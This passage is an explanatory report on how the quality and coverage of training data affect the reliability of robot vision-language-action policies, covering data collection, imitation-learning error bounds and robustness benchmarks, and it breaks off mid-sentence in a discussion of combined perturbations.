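# How training data quality and coverage affect the reliability of robot foundation policies

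## What is a robot foundation policy, and what is it trained on?

A robot foundation policy is a learned program that controls a robot, trained on a large, mixed body of data so that it can serve many tasks and often several kinds of robot. In robotics, a policy is anything that turns what a robot senses, together with any instruction, into its next movements. For a long time, researchers trained a separate policy for each robot, task and workplace, using small, purpose-made datasets. Most foundation policies today are vision-language-action models, or VLAs. A VLA starts from a network that has already learned from web data how images and text relate, and is then trained further to output robot actions.

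Google introduced the term in July 2023 with a model called RT-2. Understanding AI's *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* describes a test in which researchers put a can of Coca-Cola on a counter beside framed photographs of celebrities and told the robot to move the can to Taylor Swift. The robot did so, although she appeared nowhere in its robot data. The model had learned her name and face from web data, but it still had to learn how to close a gripper on a can from recordings of robots, which are much harder to get.

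The main current model families are Physical Intelligence's π series, NVIDIA's GR00T, LingBot-VLA, Qwen-VLA and Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) announced the second generation of Gemini Robotics in July. Most recent VLAs have 3 to 7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), according to *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026), a survey of 89 works. *Understanding the AI That Drives Robots* (Construction Physics) leaves open whether VLAs will remain the main approach. Some developers now build world-action models, which predict future camera images as well as actions.

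### From an instruction to a movement

*ActPrune* (2026), a paper on making VLAs run faster, uses the instruction "Pick a towel and place it in the basket" as an example. Two cameras film the scene, one fixed in place and one on the robot's wrist. The software cuts each image into a grid of small patches, and a vision encoder turns each patch into a token, a list of numbers that the rest of the network can process. The words of the instruction also become tokens, and most systems add the current positions of the robot's joints. From these inputs, the network predicts an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions. Each action gives a movement of the robot's hand and a setting for its gripper.

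*Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation* (Allshire, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes policies for a two-armed robot. Their input is three images of 224 by 224 pixels, 14 joint readings and the instruction. Their output is a chunk of 30 successive sets of target joint positions, which covers one second of movement at 30 steps a second.

RT-2 produced its actions the way a language model produces words, one token after another, and its largest version managed only one to three decisions a second. Many newer VLAs attach a smaller network, called an action expert, which starts from random numbers and refines them over several passes into a smooth movement. This technique (flow matching or the related method, diffusion) also works better when there is more than one right answer. If some demonstrators reach around a basket to the left and others to the right, averaging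 their movements would send the robot straight into the basket, but the model can represent both routes without averaging them. The π0.7 model joins a 4-billion-parameter vision-language model to an 860-million-parameter action expert (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026, *π0.7*).

The robot then carries out the chunk, often only the first part of it, and the cameras capture new images. The hand may now be above the towel or two centimetres to one side of it, and the model predicts the next chunk from that position. Most VLAs use only the current images and keep no record of earlier ones. For longer tasks, some first generate a smaller instruction. For example, the model in *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) can turn "put away the dishes" into "pick up the plate" and then predict the chunk for the plate.

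### Learning by imitation

A robot foundation policy learns mainly from demonstrations. A demonstration is one recorded performance of a task, stored as a sequence of observations and actions. During training, the model predicts actions from the robot's sensor readings at one moment in the recording. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the difference between those predictions and the actions the demonstrator took. This is called imitation learning, or behaviour cloning. Training maximises the average of log π(A | o, ℓ) over the dataset, where A is the recorded chunk of actions, o is the observation, ℓ is the instruction, and π(A | o, ℓ) is the probability that the policy assigns to the chunk.

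That expression does not measure whether the towel lands in the basket, so a policy can match the recordings closely and still fail. Allshire and colleagues compared statistics from training with results on real robots across many versions of their models. The training loss, computed on recordings held back from training, had no significant relation to success. The distance between predicted and recorded chunks on the same recordings was a better predictor, but it still could not reliably predict success rates. Measuring how often a policy works requires rollouts, which are attempts at the task with the policy in control.

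Developers usually pretrain a model on a large mixed dataset, then fine-tune it on a smaller one for a particular robot or task. For π0.5, Black and colleagues had about 400 hours of recordings from mobile robots in real homes, the setting they were targeting. The other 97.6 percent of the pretraining examples came from sources such as other robots, laboratory tasks and captioned web images. Mixing the target robot's data with other sources is called co-training. Fine-tuning then specialised the model for household work. Physical Intelligence now offers fine-tuning as a service (*Frontier Models for Every Robot*, 2026), in which customers upload their own data and the company supplies the model and the computers. Parada reports that a version of Gemini Robotics 2 adapts to a new two-armed robot with typically fewer than 200 examples.

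### Where the recordings come from

The standard way to collect training data is teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot while the system logs camera images, commands, joint positions and the outcome. The recorded actions suit the robot because the robot performed them. However, each recording occupies a robot and an operator, and Potter (2026), in *How to Train Your Robot*, adds that operators often cannot feel what the gripper touches, which hurts delicate work. His understanding is that only a fraction of teleoperated data ends up being useful. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from Shanghai AI Laboratory, points out that the control setup also affects the recorded movements through delay, viewpoint and strain on the operator. Robots with wheels are harder to teleoperate because, as *Single-Controller Teleoperation and Multimodal Dataset Generation for a Mobile Manipulator*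 (2026) notes, the operator must drive and grasp at the same time.

With a hand-held gripper, people can record demonstrations without a robot. In the best-known design, the Universal Manipulation Interface (UMI), a person carries a gripper with a camera at the wrist while software tracks the gripper's path. One UMI dataset contains 1,400 demonstrations of arranging cups in 30 locations, which would have been laborious to collect if people had to move a robot arm between them. Some companies instead have workers wear gloves or exoskeletons that make them move more like a robot. These devices record the path of the tool but not the joint positions of any robot, so developers must still check that their own arm can reach every point on the path and keep to the recorded timing.

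Video of people at work is even cheaper. In May 2026, the startup Shift offered New Yorkers free apartment cleaning by cleaners with cameras under the brims of their caps, according to a later Understanding AI article on robot data. Such footage shows a wide variety of objects, rooms and sequences of steps, but it contains no robot commands or contact forces. Software can estimate the path of a hand from the images, but the estimate is only a substitute for a recorded action, and a robot's gripper differs from a human hand.

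In simulation, every quantity is known exactly and scenes are easy to vary. The Allen Institute for AI generated 5,704 hours of simulated movement across 94,200 environments, and a model trained on this data could put a real apple on a real plate. The researchers used only rigid objects and objects with joints such as hinges, because simulators still model cloth, food and tight insertions poorly. Simulation has been far more useful for teaching robots to walk, where a virtual robot can improve by trial and error, than for teaching them to handle objects.

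Finally, robots can record their own attempts. These recordings include slips and near misses that a skilled demonstrator rarely produces, as well as the states the policy itself reaches. But a policy left alone tends to repeat what it already does, and a person or an automated system has to reset the objects and judge each result. Many teams therefore let a person take over when an attempt goes wrong and record the correction too.

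### How much data there is

A language model can be trained on any existing text by predicting the rest of a passage from its first part. Potter cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI of about 300 trillion tokens of usable text. Ordinary life has not produced a comparable stock of robot data. The many cooking videos on the web, for example, don't include the motor commands that would make a particular robot stir the pot. People have to record observations and actions together on purpose, and with teleoperation they can do so no faster than the robot can move.

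The table lists the main public datasets. Counts for the first three come from *Physical AI*, which checked the releases in October 2026. Their task counts come from *OSCAR* (2026), a paper on a robot world model. The hours for Open X-Embodiment come from Davison's *The data gap that's holding back robotics*. Allshire and colleagues, who created ABC-130K, describe it as the largest open teleoperation dataset.

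| Dataset | Recordings | Hours | Make-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open X-Embodiment | over 1,000,000 | about 2,000 | 22 kinds of robot, pooled from 21 institutions |
| DROID | 76,000 | 350 | one type of arm, 86 tasks, 564 real scenes |
| AgiBot World | 1,003,672 | about 3,000 | two-armed robots, 217 tasks in five staged settings |
| ABC-130K | 134,806 | 3,553 | one inexpensive two-armed robot, 195 tasks |

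The datasets rank differently by number of recordings than by hours. Open X-Embodiment has more than seven times as many recordings as ABC-130K but only a little more than half the hours, because its recordings average about seven seconds and ABC-130K's average about a minute and a half. Adding up the rows would count some data twice, because Open X-Embodiment pools other datasets, including DROID.

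Company collections are larger, and outsiders mostly cannot examine them. π0, the first of its series, used about 10,000 hours of robot data in 2024, and LingBot-VLA used about 20,000 in 2026. Kadam and Parsa give only "tens of thousands of hours" for a later π model. The data supplier Scale AI told Davison that it had collected more than 100,000 hours within a year. Human video datasets can be larger still. GR00T N1.7 used 20,000 hours of human video, and Dyna Robotics (2026) announced a model pretrained on over 1 million. An hour of human video does not give a robot the same amount to copy as an hour of teleoperation, so the two are not directly comparable.

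### Coverage, quality, reliability and robustness

Suppose a team wants a robot to load mugs into a dishwasher. The team records 5,000 demonstrations in one kitchen, with one set of mugs, and trains a policy on this data.

Coverage is the extent to which the training data represents the situations the robot will meet in use, so it can be assessed only once somebody says where the robot will work. If the robot will only ever work in that kitchen, coverage may be good, provided that the recordings include evening light, a half-full rack and a mug lying on its side. If the team means to sell the robot to households generally, the same 5,000 demonstrations cover almost none of the situations it will meet.

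Data quality is how useful the recorded actions are for learning. It drops if the operator fumbles, if a mug is labeled "plate", or if half the demonstrations place mugs with the handle on the left and half with it on the right for no visible reason. Quality also depends on the purpose. A clean recording of a dropped mug can teach a model to predict accidents, but a policy that copies the recording will learn to drop mugs. Some developers grade their recordings for this reason. Ai and colleagues, for example, give training episodes a quality score from 1 to 5 and mark the stretches that contain mistakes. Data curation means choosing, weighting or removing data to get a better policy.

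Reliability is how often the policy completes its task, without help, under its intended operating conditions. For example, it might succeed in 95 of 100 attempts in the original kitchen. Robustness is how much of that success rate survives a distribution shift, which is a difference between the conditions in the training data and those the robot meets in use. If the same policy succeeds in 38 of 100 attempts in the house next door, it has kept two fifths of its success rate. One possible cause of the drop is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right action in the recordings without determining it. In the first kitchen, the dishwasher was always to the right of the window, so a policy that had learned to head right of the window would have seemed competent there.

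These percentages also depend on what counts as success. In an early comparison of designs, Allshire and colleagues tested policies on turning mugs upright in real-world trials. The best policy completed the whole task in 2 percent of attempts but got through 35 percent of it on average.

If the team recorded 5,000 more demonstrations in the same kitchen, it would double the hours of data but add hardly any new situations. *Physical AI* warns that repeated successes and stretches without movement also make a dataset larger without making it more varied. A long list of task names doesn't guarantee variety either, because "tidy the desk" can mean putting away three pens or sorting a heap of papers and cables. Real datasets are often broad in one respect and narrow in another. DROID spans 564 scenes, but most of its tasks are a single pick-and-place step. AgiBot World has a million recordings,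 but they come from only five types of setting, all staged.

The team could instead send untrained helpers to fifty kitchens and get varied but poorly executed demonstrations. Open X-Embodiment partly has this problem. Allshire and colleagues find it hard to use because its quality varies widely and its descriptions of tasks and actions contain errors. For its own experiments, the project converted every robot's actions into the same seven-number format, but the source datasets measure movement from different reference points, and some record positions where others record speeds. Even in correct entries, the same seven values can therefore move two robots in different ways.

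## Why do copied skills fail in situations the data does not cover?

Imitation learning trains a policy on the situations a demonstrator met. The policy's own mistakes can soon take the robot out of those situations, which makes further mistakes more likely, a process researchers call compounding error. For example, a robot loading a dishwasher might close its gripper a centimetre too far to one side and tilt the mug. The operator gripped mugs cleanly during the demonstrations, so hardly any recording contains a tilted one. The policy must now predict the next action chunk from images unlike those in its training data, and its prediction is likely to be worse than the last. The robot carries the mug to the rack at the usual height, the low edge catches on a plate, and the mug twists further.

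A learned policy influences its own future inputs, so one mistake can make the next decision harder. An image classifier doesn't have this problem, because mislabeling one photograph doesn't make the next one harder to label. The usual theory of supervised learning assumes that training and test examples come independently from the same source. Ross and Bagnell (2010) pointed out in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that a learned policy breaks this assumption, and they worked out how much this can hurt its performance.

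### What one mistake can cost

Ross and Bagnell analyzed tasks of T steps in which each step receives a penalty between 0 (fine) and 1 (as bad as possible). They proved that if a policy chooses a different action from the expert with probability e, averaged over the situations the expert visits, its total penalty exceeds the expert's by at most eT².

Suppose a policy runs for 100 steps (T = 100) and has a 0.001 chance of making its first mistake at each step (e = 0.001). In the worst case it never recovers, so every later step is also a mistake. A first mistake at step 1 then leads to 100 mistakes in total, one at step 2 leads to 99, and so on down to 1. These totals sum to 5,050, which multiplied by 0.001 gives about 5 expected mistakes. The published formula, eT², is looser and gives 10. If mistakes had no effect on later steps, the expected number would be only eT, or 0.1.

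The figure of 10 therefore means at most ten bad steps per rollout on average, while 0.1 means one bad step in every ten rollouts. Neither figure is the share of rollouts that fail. If mistakes are independent, about 90 percent of rollouts contain none. In the other 10 percent, a mistake may spoil one step or every step after it, depending on whether the policy can recover. For a task of 1,000 steps, the linear figure rises to 1 and eT² rises to 1,000. The eT² bound then guarantees nothing, because a rollout can't have more than 1,000 bad steps anyway.

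The quadratic growth is more than an artefact of the proof. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites a problem in which a program predicts a sequence and each output becomes the next input. With the same e and T, the paper's formula for this problem gives about 4.7 expected mistakes.

### Asking the expert about the robot's own mistakes

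The same paper introduced an algorithm called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). It first trains a policy on ordinary demonstrations. The policy then runs the task, and the expert labels each state it reaches with the action the expert would have taken there. The algorithm adds these labeled states to the dataset, trains a new policy on everything collected so far, and repeats. If the policy tends to tilt mugs, the dataset soon contains examples of tilted mugs and the right response to them.

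Ross and colleagues proved that a policy with error e on the states it reaches itself has an extra cost of at most ueT, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert needs one extra step to recover, u is 1 and the bound for the example is 0.1. If the expert needs five, the bound is 0.5. If the mug breaks, no expert can recover, so u can be as large as 100 and the bound returns to 10.

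DAgger's guarantee also requires a policy that can fit the expert's labels on this wider range of states, which may be harder than reaching an error of 0.001 on clean demonstrations. The proof assumes a strongly convex training loss (roughly, bowl-shaped with a single lowest point), which large neural networks do not have. Even if both conditions held, the guarantee would not cover a VLA trained only on a fixed set of demonstrations, because nobody has labelled the states it reaches. Some teams record corrections when a person takes over from the robot, and these are closer to the labels DAgger needs.

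### When the length of the task stops mattering

For more than a decade, many researchers took the quadratic bound as a reason to prefer interactive methods such as DAgger. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, found that plain imitation can do much better under certain conditions. For an expert who always acts the same way in the same state, they proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the policy's expected reward falls short of the expert's by at most

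8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n,

where R is the largest total reward for the task, |Π| is the number of policies the training algorithm can choose from, and n is the number of demonstrations. T does not appear. If the only reward is 1 for a finished task, R is 1 however long the task takes. If every step earns a reward, R grows with T and so does the bound, but only linearly.

Their proof uses the probability that the policy departs from the expert at least once during a whole rollout. This probability is the same whether it is measured on the expert's runs or the policy's own, so demonstrations alone are enough to estimate it. Training with the log loss, which penalises a policy for giving the recorded action a low probability, makes a departure less likely as the number of demonstrations grows. Because the same network chooses the action at every step, a longer task doesn't by itself mean the network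 has more to learn.

In simulated walking and an Atari game, Foster and colleagues saw no loss of performance relative to the expert as they lengthened the task. They also proved that interactive methods cannot improve on this result in general without further assumptions about the available policies.

A VLA meets some of the conditions. It uses the same parameters at every step, and a single reward for success is a natural way to score a robot task. VLAs that output actions as tokens usually train with the log loss, while flow-matching models use a related objective. The condition most in doubt is that the available policies must include the expert, because a human operator remembers what has just happened and most VLAs do not.

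In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) found that they could predict the operator's action better from the observation ten steps earlier than from the current one. They used Libero-90, a set of 90 simulated tasks with human demonstrations. In one task, operators reached for a drawer handle, paused for several steps while the images barely changed, and then pulled. A policy that uses only the current image and predicts one action at a time therefore has to choose between waiting and pulling at random, and in rollouts it left the demonstrated path at this point.

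The number of demonstrations needed also depends on how consistently the operator acts. If an expert sometimes acts differently in the same state, Foster and colleagues' bound shrinks with the square root of the number of demonstrations instead of the number itself, so halving the bound can take four times as many demonstrations.

### Continuous movements

The bounds from 2010 and 2024 also require the policy to match the expert's action exactly most of the time. That is possible when there are only a few options, such as the buttons on a game controller. But a robot's joint can stop at any angle, so a policy will practically never match the expert's angle to every decimal place. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that the average distance from the expert's action can shrink towards zero while the probability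 of an exact match stays at zero. The error rate e in the formula eT² would then be 1, making the bound useless. Counting near misses as matches would lower e, but those small deviations may themselves grow.

In a simplified example from their paper, x is the robot's deviation from its path and u is its correction. The next deviation is either ρx + u or −ρx + u, with ρ greater than 1, and the learner doesn't know which. The expert knows, and stays exactly on the path. There x is 0 and the two systems look identical, so no number of perfect demonstrations can reveal the sign of the ρx term. Near the path, any smooth policy behaves roughly like u = kx for some number k, so each step multiplies the deviation by roughly ρ + k in one system and k − ρ in the other. Whatever the value of k, at least one of these multipliers has a size of ρ or more, so the deviation keeps growing in at least one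 of the two systems.

Simchowitz and colleagues extended the argument to stable systems, in which the effect of a small push dies away exponentially. They constructed a family of such problems in which a policy can closely match the expert on the demonstrated states, yet its error in a rollout of T steps is larger than its error on those states by a factor of at least about 1.05^T, up to a ceiling. That factor is about 130 for 100 steps and about 17,000 for 200. The result applies to every method that learns from expert data alone and returns a "simple" policy, meaning one that is smooth, has no memory and adds either no random noise or the same noise in every state. For unstable systems, the factor can be 2^T for any kind of policy. Ignoring constants, an error of 0.001 would then grow to about 1 in ten steps.

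The theorems describe worst cases and do not show that dishwasher tasks are among them. Most VLAs also fall outside the "simple" class of policies, because they execute chunks of actions and their randomness depends on the scene. In simulations of the difficult stable system, diffusion policies did better than plain imitation, and executing chunks helped further. The 2^T result also applies to policies outside the "simple" class, but it requires unstable dynamics, such as those of a mug balanced on the edge of a rack. An arm that moves to commanded positions is roughly stable.

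VLAs that divide each movement into bins and predict a token for the bin can again match the demonstrated choice exactly, but the binning introduces rounding error. For these models, *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) gives a bound that grows with T² if the dynamics are stable and the policy is sufficiently smooth.

Simchowitz and colleagues also proved that plain imitation avoids the exponential growth in error if the expert's runs spread out enough around each point of the path and the expert reliably steers back. This holds even in a system that would be unstable without the expert. Demonstrations that are all nearly perfect lack the necessary spread.

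### Action chunks and added noise

*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) studies two common practices that can keep errors from growing exponentially: action chunking, which changes how the policy acts, and adding noise, which changes the data.

While a robot carries out a chunk of predicted actions, it doesn't respond to new images, so the policy cannot enlarge a small deviation by responding to it wrongly. If the system is stable without the policy's feedback, the deviation shrinks before the next prediction. Zhang and colleagues proved that, for such systems and with long enough chunks, the error over a whole rollout is at most a constant multiple of the error on the demonstrations, however long the task. The chunks can be fairly short, but the robot must execute them. Predicting 16 actions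 and using only the first doesn't give the guarantee. The theorem also assumes that the policy would keep its own implicit model of the system stable. In a simulated running task where the system was not stable without feedback, chunking made performance much worse.

Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, found that 12 simulated tasks mostly lacked the stability that the theorem requires, but also mostly lacked steady exponential growth in deviations. Four of the tasks used NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5, a VLA, and most of the rest used task-specific policies. Goyal added a small error to one action, about as large as the policy's typical error, and tracked the resulting deviation while the rest of the chunk or recording played out. Over 24 steps, the deviation at least halved in no more than 6 percent of the states in any task, and at least doubled in 3 to 31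 percent. In the rest it did neither. When the deviation grew, it did so mostly in the first few steps and then levelled off. Letting the policy predict again at every step rarely made a growing deviation shrink.

Chunking still works well in practice. In simulations by Lazzati and colleagues, it raised the success rate from 68.9 to 89.2 percent on Libero-90 and from 28.0 to 75.2 percent on hanging a tool on a frame. They attribute part of the gain to the use of older observations. The later actions in a chunk are based on an image taken before the latest errors built up, which is therefore closer to the training data. A policy that predicted one action at a time from an older image reached 94.0 percent on Libero-90, better than chunking, but only 51.6 percent on the tool task. Lazzati and colleagues attribute chunking's remaining advantage to the variety of delays within a chunk, which has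 an effect similar to averaging several models.

For an arm that goes almost exactly where the policy sends it, their theory also puts the growth on the order of eT² for single actions and eT²/k for chunks of k actions, where e is now a distance from the expert's action instead of a probability. With e = 0.001, T = 100 and k = 20, that is 10 against 0.5, ignoring constants. The calculation fits VLAs that output target joint positions, as long as the difficulty is in moving the arm and not in how the mug moves once the gripper touches it.

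Adding noise during data collection can help in cases where chunking doesn't. In some demonstrations, the control software adds a small random push to each of the expert's actions. The robot ends up slightly off course, the expert steers it back, and the dataset records the action the expert intended, without the push. Zhang and colleagues proved that training on an equal mixture of these runs and clean ones keeps the rollout error to at most about T times the error on the training data, even if the system is unstable without the expert. The pushes tend to drive the robot furthest in the directions where errors grow fastest, so the dataset contains the most corrections for those errors. In simulated locomotion tasks, this method matched DAgger without requiring the expert to label the policy's own mistakes.

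The proof requires smooth dynamics and an expert who can recover from the pushes. Contact is not smooth, since a gripper either touches a mug or doesn't. Zhang and colleagues add that random pushes may be unsuitable for highly dexterous robots. Typical VLA data doesn't include such pushes. *Imagining Recovery* (2026) describes VLAs as trained almost exclusively on successful demonstrations that move steadily towards the goal.

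### Drift and unfamiliar scenes

All of these results concern a robot that starts in the same range of situations as the demonstrator and then drifts out of that range through its own errors. But in a new kitchen, where the dishwasher may have a drawer instead of a door, the policy can be wrong at the first step, before any error has compounded.

None of the bounds covers the new kitchen, because each is calculated from the error rate in familiar situations. If an unfamiliar scene raises the error per step from 0.001 to 0.05, even the linear formula gives 5 errors in 100 steps instead of 0.1. DAgger would help only if someone ran it in kitchens like the new one. Pushing the arm off course in the old kitchen adds recordings of new arm positions, but not of new dishwashers. A policy that makes more errors in an unfamiliar scene also drifts off course sooner.

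A policy can fail in a familiar scene when the robot's own position is new. Suppose the gripper closes beside the mug and comes away empty. The mug has not moved, and the robot only needs to try again. According to *FLARE* (2026), a paper on recovery from failures, VLAs often fail in such a state because the demonstrations show the arm in only a narrow range of positions for each stage of the task.

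Developers can fill some of this gap without new recordings. *Is Online Interaction Necessary for Recovery?* (2026) describes a training method that alters the robot's recorded position in existing demonstrations. Only the later part of the predicted movement has to match the demonstration, so the robot can use the earlier part to correct its position. This made several types of policy more robust to drift on 51 simulated tasks, but it cannot add data about environments that nobody has recorded, such as a new kitchen.

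### Why low prediction error need not mean success

Prediction error on held-out demonstrations measures e on the expert's states. A policy can have low error on these demonstrations and no useful response to a tilted mug, because tilted mugs are no more common in them than in the training set. The held-out demonstrations also usually come from the same rooms as the training data, so the error is a poor guide to performance in new rooms.

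In an extreme example from Simchowitz and colleagues, a policy trained on their difficult stable system performed worse in rollouts as training reduced its error on held-out data. Random actions did better than every learned policy, because the system settles on its own unless something keeps disturbing it in the wrong way. Lazzati and colleagues found a milder mismatch in Libero-90, where on several tasks single-action and chunked policies predicted held-out actions about equally well but had very different success rates.

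Averaging prediction error over a whole recording also hides problems. In the drawer task, the single-action policy predicted about as well as one using older images, except around step 80, where the operator paused at the handle. Errors there hardly change the average, but the robot must get through that stretch to open the drawer. Conversely, a policy that reaches around a basket to the left when the operator went right has a large prediction error but may still do the task well.

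For some models, the loss doesn't even track the error in the predicted action. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026) compared such measures with 930 rollouts of four kinds of policy on an inexpensive real arm. In training curves from 70 runs, the loss and the action error moved in opposite directions for diffusion and flow-matching policies. The loss is computed separately for each refining pass, whereas the robot executes the finished movement. This may help explain why Allshire and colleagues found the distance between predicted and recorded chunks more informative than the loss. Even that distance, however, is measured at states the demonstrator reached.

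## How far does performance fall when conditions change?

Researchers have to measure how often a policy will work in a new kitchen because the theory of imitation learning does not predict it. Most do so in simulation, where they can change one feature of a scene, keep the rest fixed and run thousands of rollouts. Many of these tests build on LIBERO, a 2023 benchmark in which a simulated arm handles household objects. Teams usually report results on 40 of its tasks, such as putting a can of alphabet soup in a basket or two moka pots on a stove.

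Several policies now complete more than 95 percent of LIBERO attempts, but *LIBERO-X* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the test scenes closely resemble the training scenes. The objects start in slightly different positions, and little else changes. Most scenes have only one or a few tasks, and the demonstrations of each task follow much the same path. A policy can therefore succeed with a shortcut, such as reaching for the soup can's usual place, without recognising the can or using the instruction. A policy that did both would get the same score, so a result of 97 percent shows reliability under the training conditions but is almost no evidence of robustness.

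*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a larger benchmark built on the same tasks, gives examples of policies that repeat a familiar motion regardless of the scene or instruction. When the researchers removed the soup can, the arm still made the grasping movement, and when they moved the can, the arm reached for the can's usual place. When they replaced the instruction with meaningless tokens, the arm moved almost exactly as before. The paper gives no count of how often this happens and notes that such examples do not prove memorisation.

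*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured how changing the instruction affects OpenVLA-OFT, an open VLA with 7 billion parameters. With a blank instruction, the model put grocery items in a basket about as often as with the original instruction, and its success rate fell clearly only on the longest tasks. When the instruction named a different object in the same scene, success dropped to nearly zero because the arm usually carried out the original task. In one rollout, the arm picked up the alphabet soup when the instruction was to pick up the butter.

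### One change at a time

Fei and colleagues tested ten policies on LIBERO tasks under seven kinds of change. Without these changes, the policies' success rates ranged from 76.5 to 97.6 percent. The table shows the average drop in success rate across the ten policies, in percentage points.

| Change | What varied | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Distance, position and angle of the fixed camera | 62 |
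| Robot's starting position | Joint angles of the arm | 60 |
| Image noise | Blur, fog and distortion | 40 |
| Object layout | Extra objects, or a new position for the target | 30 |
| Lighting | Colour, direction, highlights and shadows | 30 |
| Instruction | Longer, indirect or reworded text | 25 |
| Background | Textures of walls, floor and table | 23 |

The order depends partly on how large the researchers made each change. They turned the camera by only 2 to 10 degrees in some scenes, but in others they moved it up to twice as far away or well around the side of the table. Performance would have fallen less if the camera changes had been smaller.

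The averages also hide large differences between policies. Under the camera changes, UniVLA fell from 95.2 to 4.3 percent, while π0-FAST, a version of π0 that outputs actions as tokens, fell only from 85.5 to 66.4. The layout figure combines the effects of adding objects to the table, which made little difference to five of the ten policies, and moving the target object, which caused a large drop.

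*LIBERO-Pro2.0* covers more kinds of change and more recent policies. It defines 22 changes made before a task starts and 20 made while the robot is working, and tests 17 policies on eight tasks. Twelve of the policies are VLAs, three are world-action models and two are designed for robustness. Success ranged from 63.8 to 98.5 percent under normal conditions. It fell to between 33.9 and 71.2 percent when the change came before the task, and to between 35.3 and 81.8 percent when it came during the task. The average losses were about 32 and 26.5 points, respectively. These figures are averages over all the changes in each group, and the table gives them for six of the policies.

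| Policy | Normal success (%) | Changed before the task (%) | Changed during the task (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VA | 98.5 | 68.7 | 81.8 |
| FastWAM | 97.8 | 55.9 | 70.1 |
| MolmoAct2 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 76.9 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 58.9 | 64.6 |
| π0.5 | 93.3 | 66.7 | 73.8 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 90.4 | 60.0 | 63.9 |

Policies that scored higher under normal conditions were not always more robust. FastWAM beat π0.5 by 4.5 points there, but π0.5 did better in both of the other columns.

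Every policy's success rate is far from its average on at least one type of change. π0.5 succeeded in 94.2 percent of attempts with a new table texture, 93.3 percent with a reworded instruction and 92.5 percent with extra clutter, all close to its normal rate. It succeeded in only 17.5 percent when an obstacle narrowed the arm's path, and in none when the camera was shifted. Its average of 66.7 percent counts every type of change equally, so it would predict performance in a real workplace only if each type were equally common there.

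Changes in timing reduced success the most for most policies. With a fixed delay, or a change in how often the robot acted or predicted again, 15 of the 17 policies succeeded in 5 percent of attempts or fewer. The other two, X-VLA and LingBot-VA, still succeeded in 71.7 and 86.7 percent. LingBot-VA also succeeded in about 89 percent of attempts with the narrowed path, but it fell to 12 percent when the fit between an object and its container changed, while π0.5 succeeded in 70 percent under the same change.

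The tests used published versions of each policy, which had probably already been trained on these eight LIBERO tasks. The losses therefore come from changed conditions, not unfamiliar tasks. Further training on altered scenes recovers part of the loss in both LIBERO-Plus and LIBERO-Pro2.0.

### Changes during a task

Changing conditions during a task tests whether a policy can respond to new images. π0.5 still succeeded in more than 90 percent of attempts when researchers rearranged irrelevant objects, temporarily changed the lighting or restated the instruction. It succeeded in 50.4 percent when they moved the target as the arm approached it, about 20 percent when they blocked the place where the object had to go, and about 16 percent when they moved the camera.

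To test whether the policies used their camera input, the researchers froze the images just before some of the changes, for about an eighth of a normal run. In one test, an object the robot was carrying ended up back on the table. π0.5 recovered in 65.3 percent of attempts with live images and 19.4 percent with frozen ones, so it was clearly using the live images.

An obstacle in the arm's path had the opposite effect. π0.5 succeeded in 21.1 percent of attempts with live images and 41.3 percent with frozen images. Cosmos Policy, a world-action model, went from 9.0 to 50.0 percent. Two of the three other policies given this test also did better with frozen images. The researchers had left a collision-free route around the obstacle. The result suggests that the unfamiliar image disrupted these policies more than the obstacle itself did.

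### Several changes at once

When a robot is moved to a new house, the lighting, mugs and layout all change at once. If each change caused failures independently, a team could test the changes separately and multiply the success rates.

π0.5 succeeded in 70.0 percent of attempts when the LIBERO-Pro2.0 researchers altered the fit between an object and the opening it had to go into. It succeeded in 92.5 percent when they altered an object's colour or surface. Independent failures would predict 0.700 × 0.925, or about 65 percent, under both changes. In fact it succeeded in 12.5 percent.

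The 65 percent prediction is slightly too low, because π0.5 also fails in 6.7 percent of normal attempts and multiplying the two success rates counts those failures twice. A fairer method is to multiply the normal success rate of 93.3 percent by the share of it that the policy keeps under each change. The policy keeps 75 percent (70.0/93.3) under the first change and 99 percent (92.5/93.3) under the second. This predicts a success rate of about 69 percent, which makes the gap even larger.

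However, there are good reasons to doubt the 12.5 percent. All five policies tested scored between 9.2 and 12.9 percent, although their scores differ widely on other tests. The test used eight tasks, so a policy that always completed one and always failed the other seven would score exactly 12.5 percent. Scores clustered in the same way in the two other combinations that included the altered opening. Perhaps combining the changes made most of the tasks impossible. Human reviewers checked 1,648 scenes in six rounds, but applying the 42 single changes to each of the 40 tasks would already produce 1,680 scenes, which leaves no room for the combinations.

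π0.5 succeeded in about 20 percent of attempts when something blocked the place where the object had to go, but in 73.8 percent when the arm was also knocked out of position. Adding a difficulty should not raise the success rate this much, so the combined scenes probably did not apply the changes in the same way as the separate tests.

Other pairs of changes had roughly the combined effect expected if each acted independently. π0.5 scored 91.7 percent with degraded images and 93.3 percent with a reworded instruction. Multiplying these scores gives an expected 85.6 percent with both changes, and the model scored 86.3 percent.

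Fei and colleagues provide better evidence that combined changes can be worse than the sum of their parts. They tested OpenVLA-OFT on pairs drawn from six kinds of change, with 2,000 trials for each condition. Their measure is the covariance of the two changes among successful attempts. Its sign depends only on whether

s₁₁ × s₀₀ is larger or smaller than s₁₀ × s₀₁,

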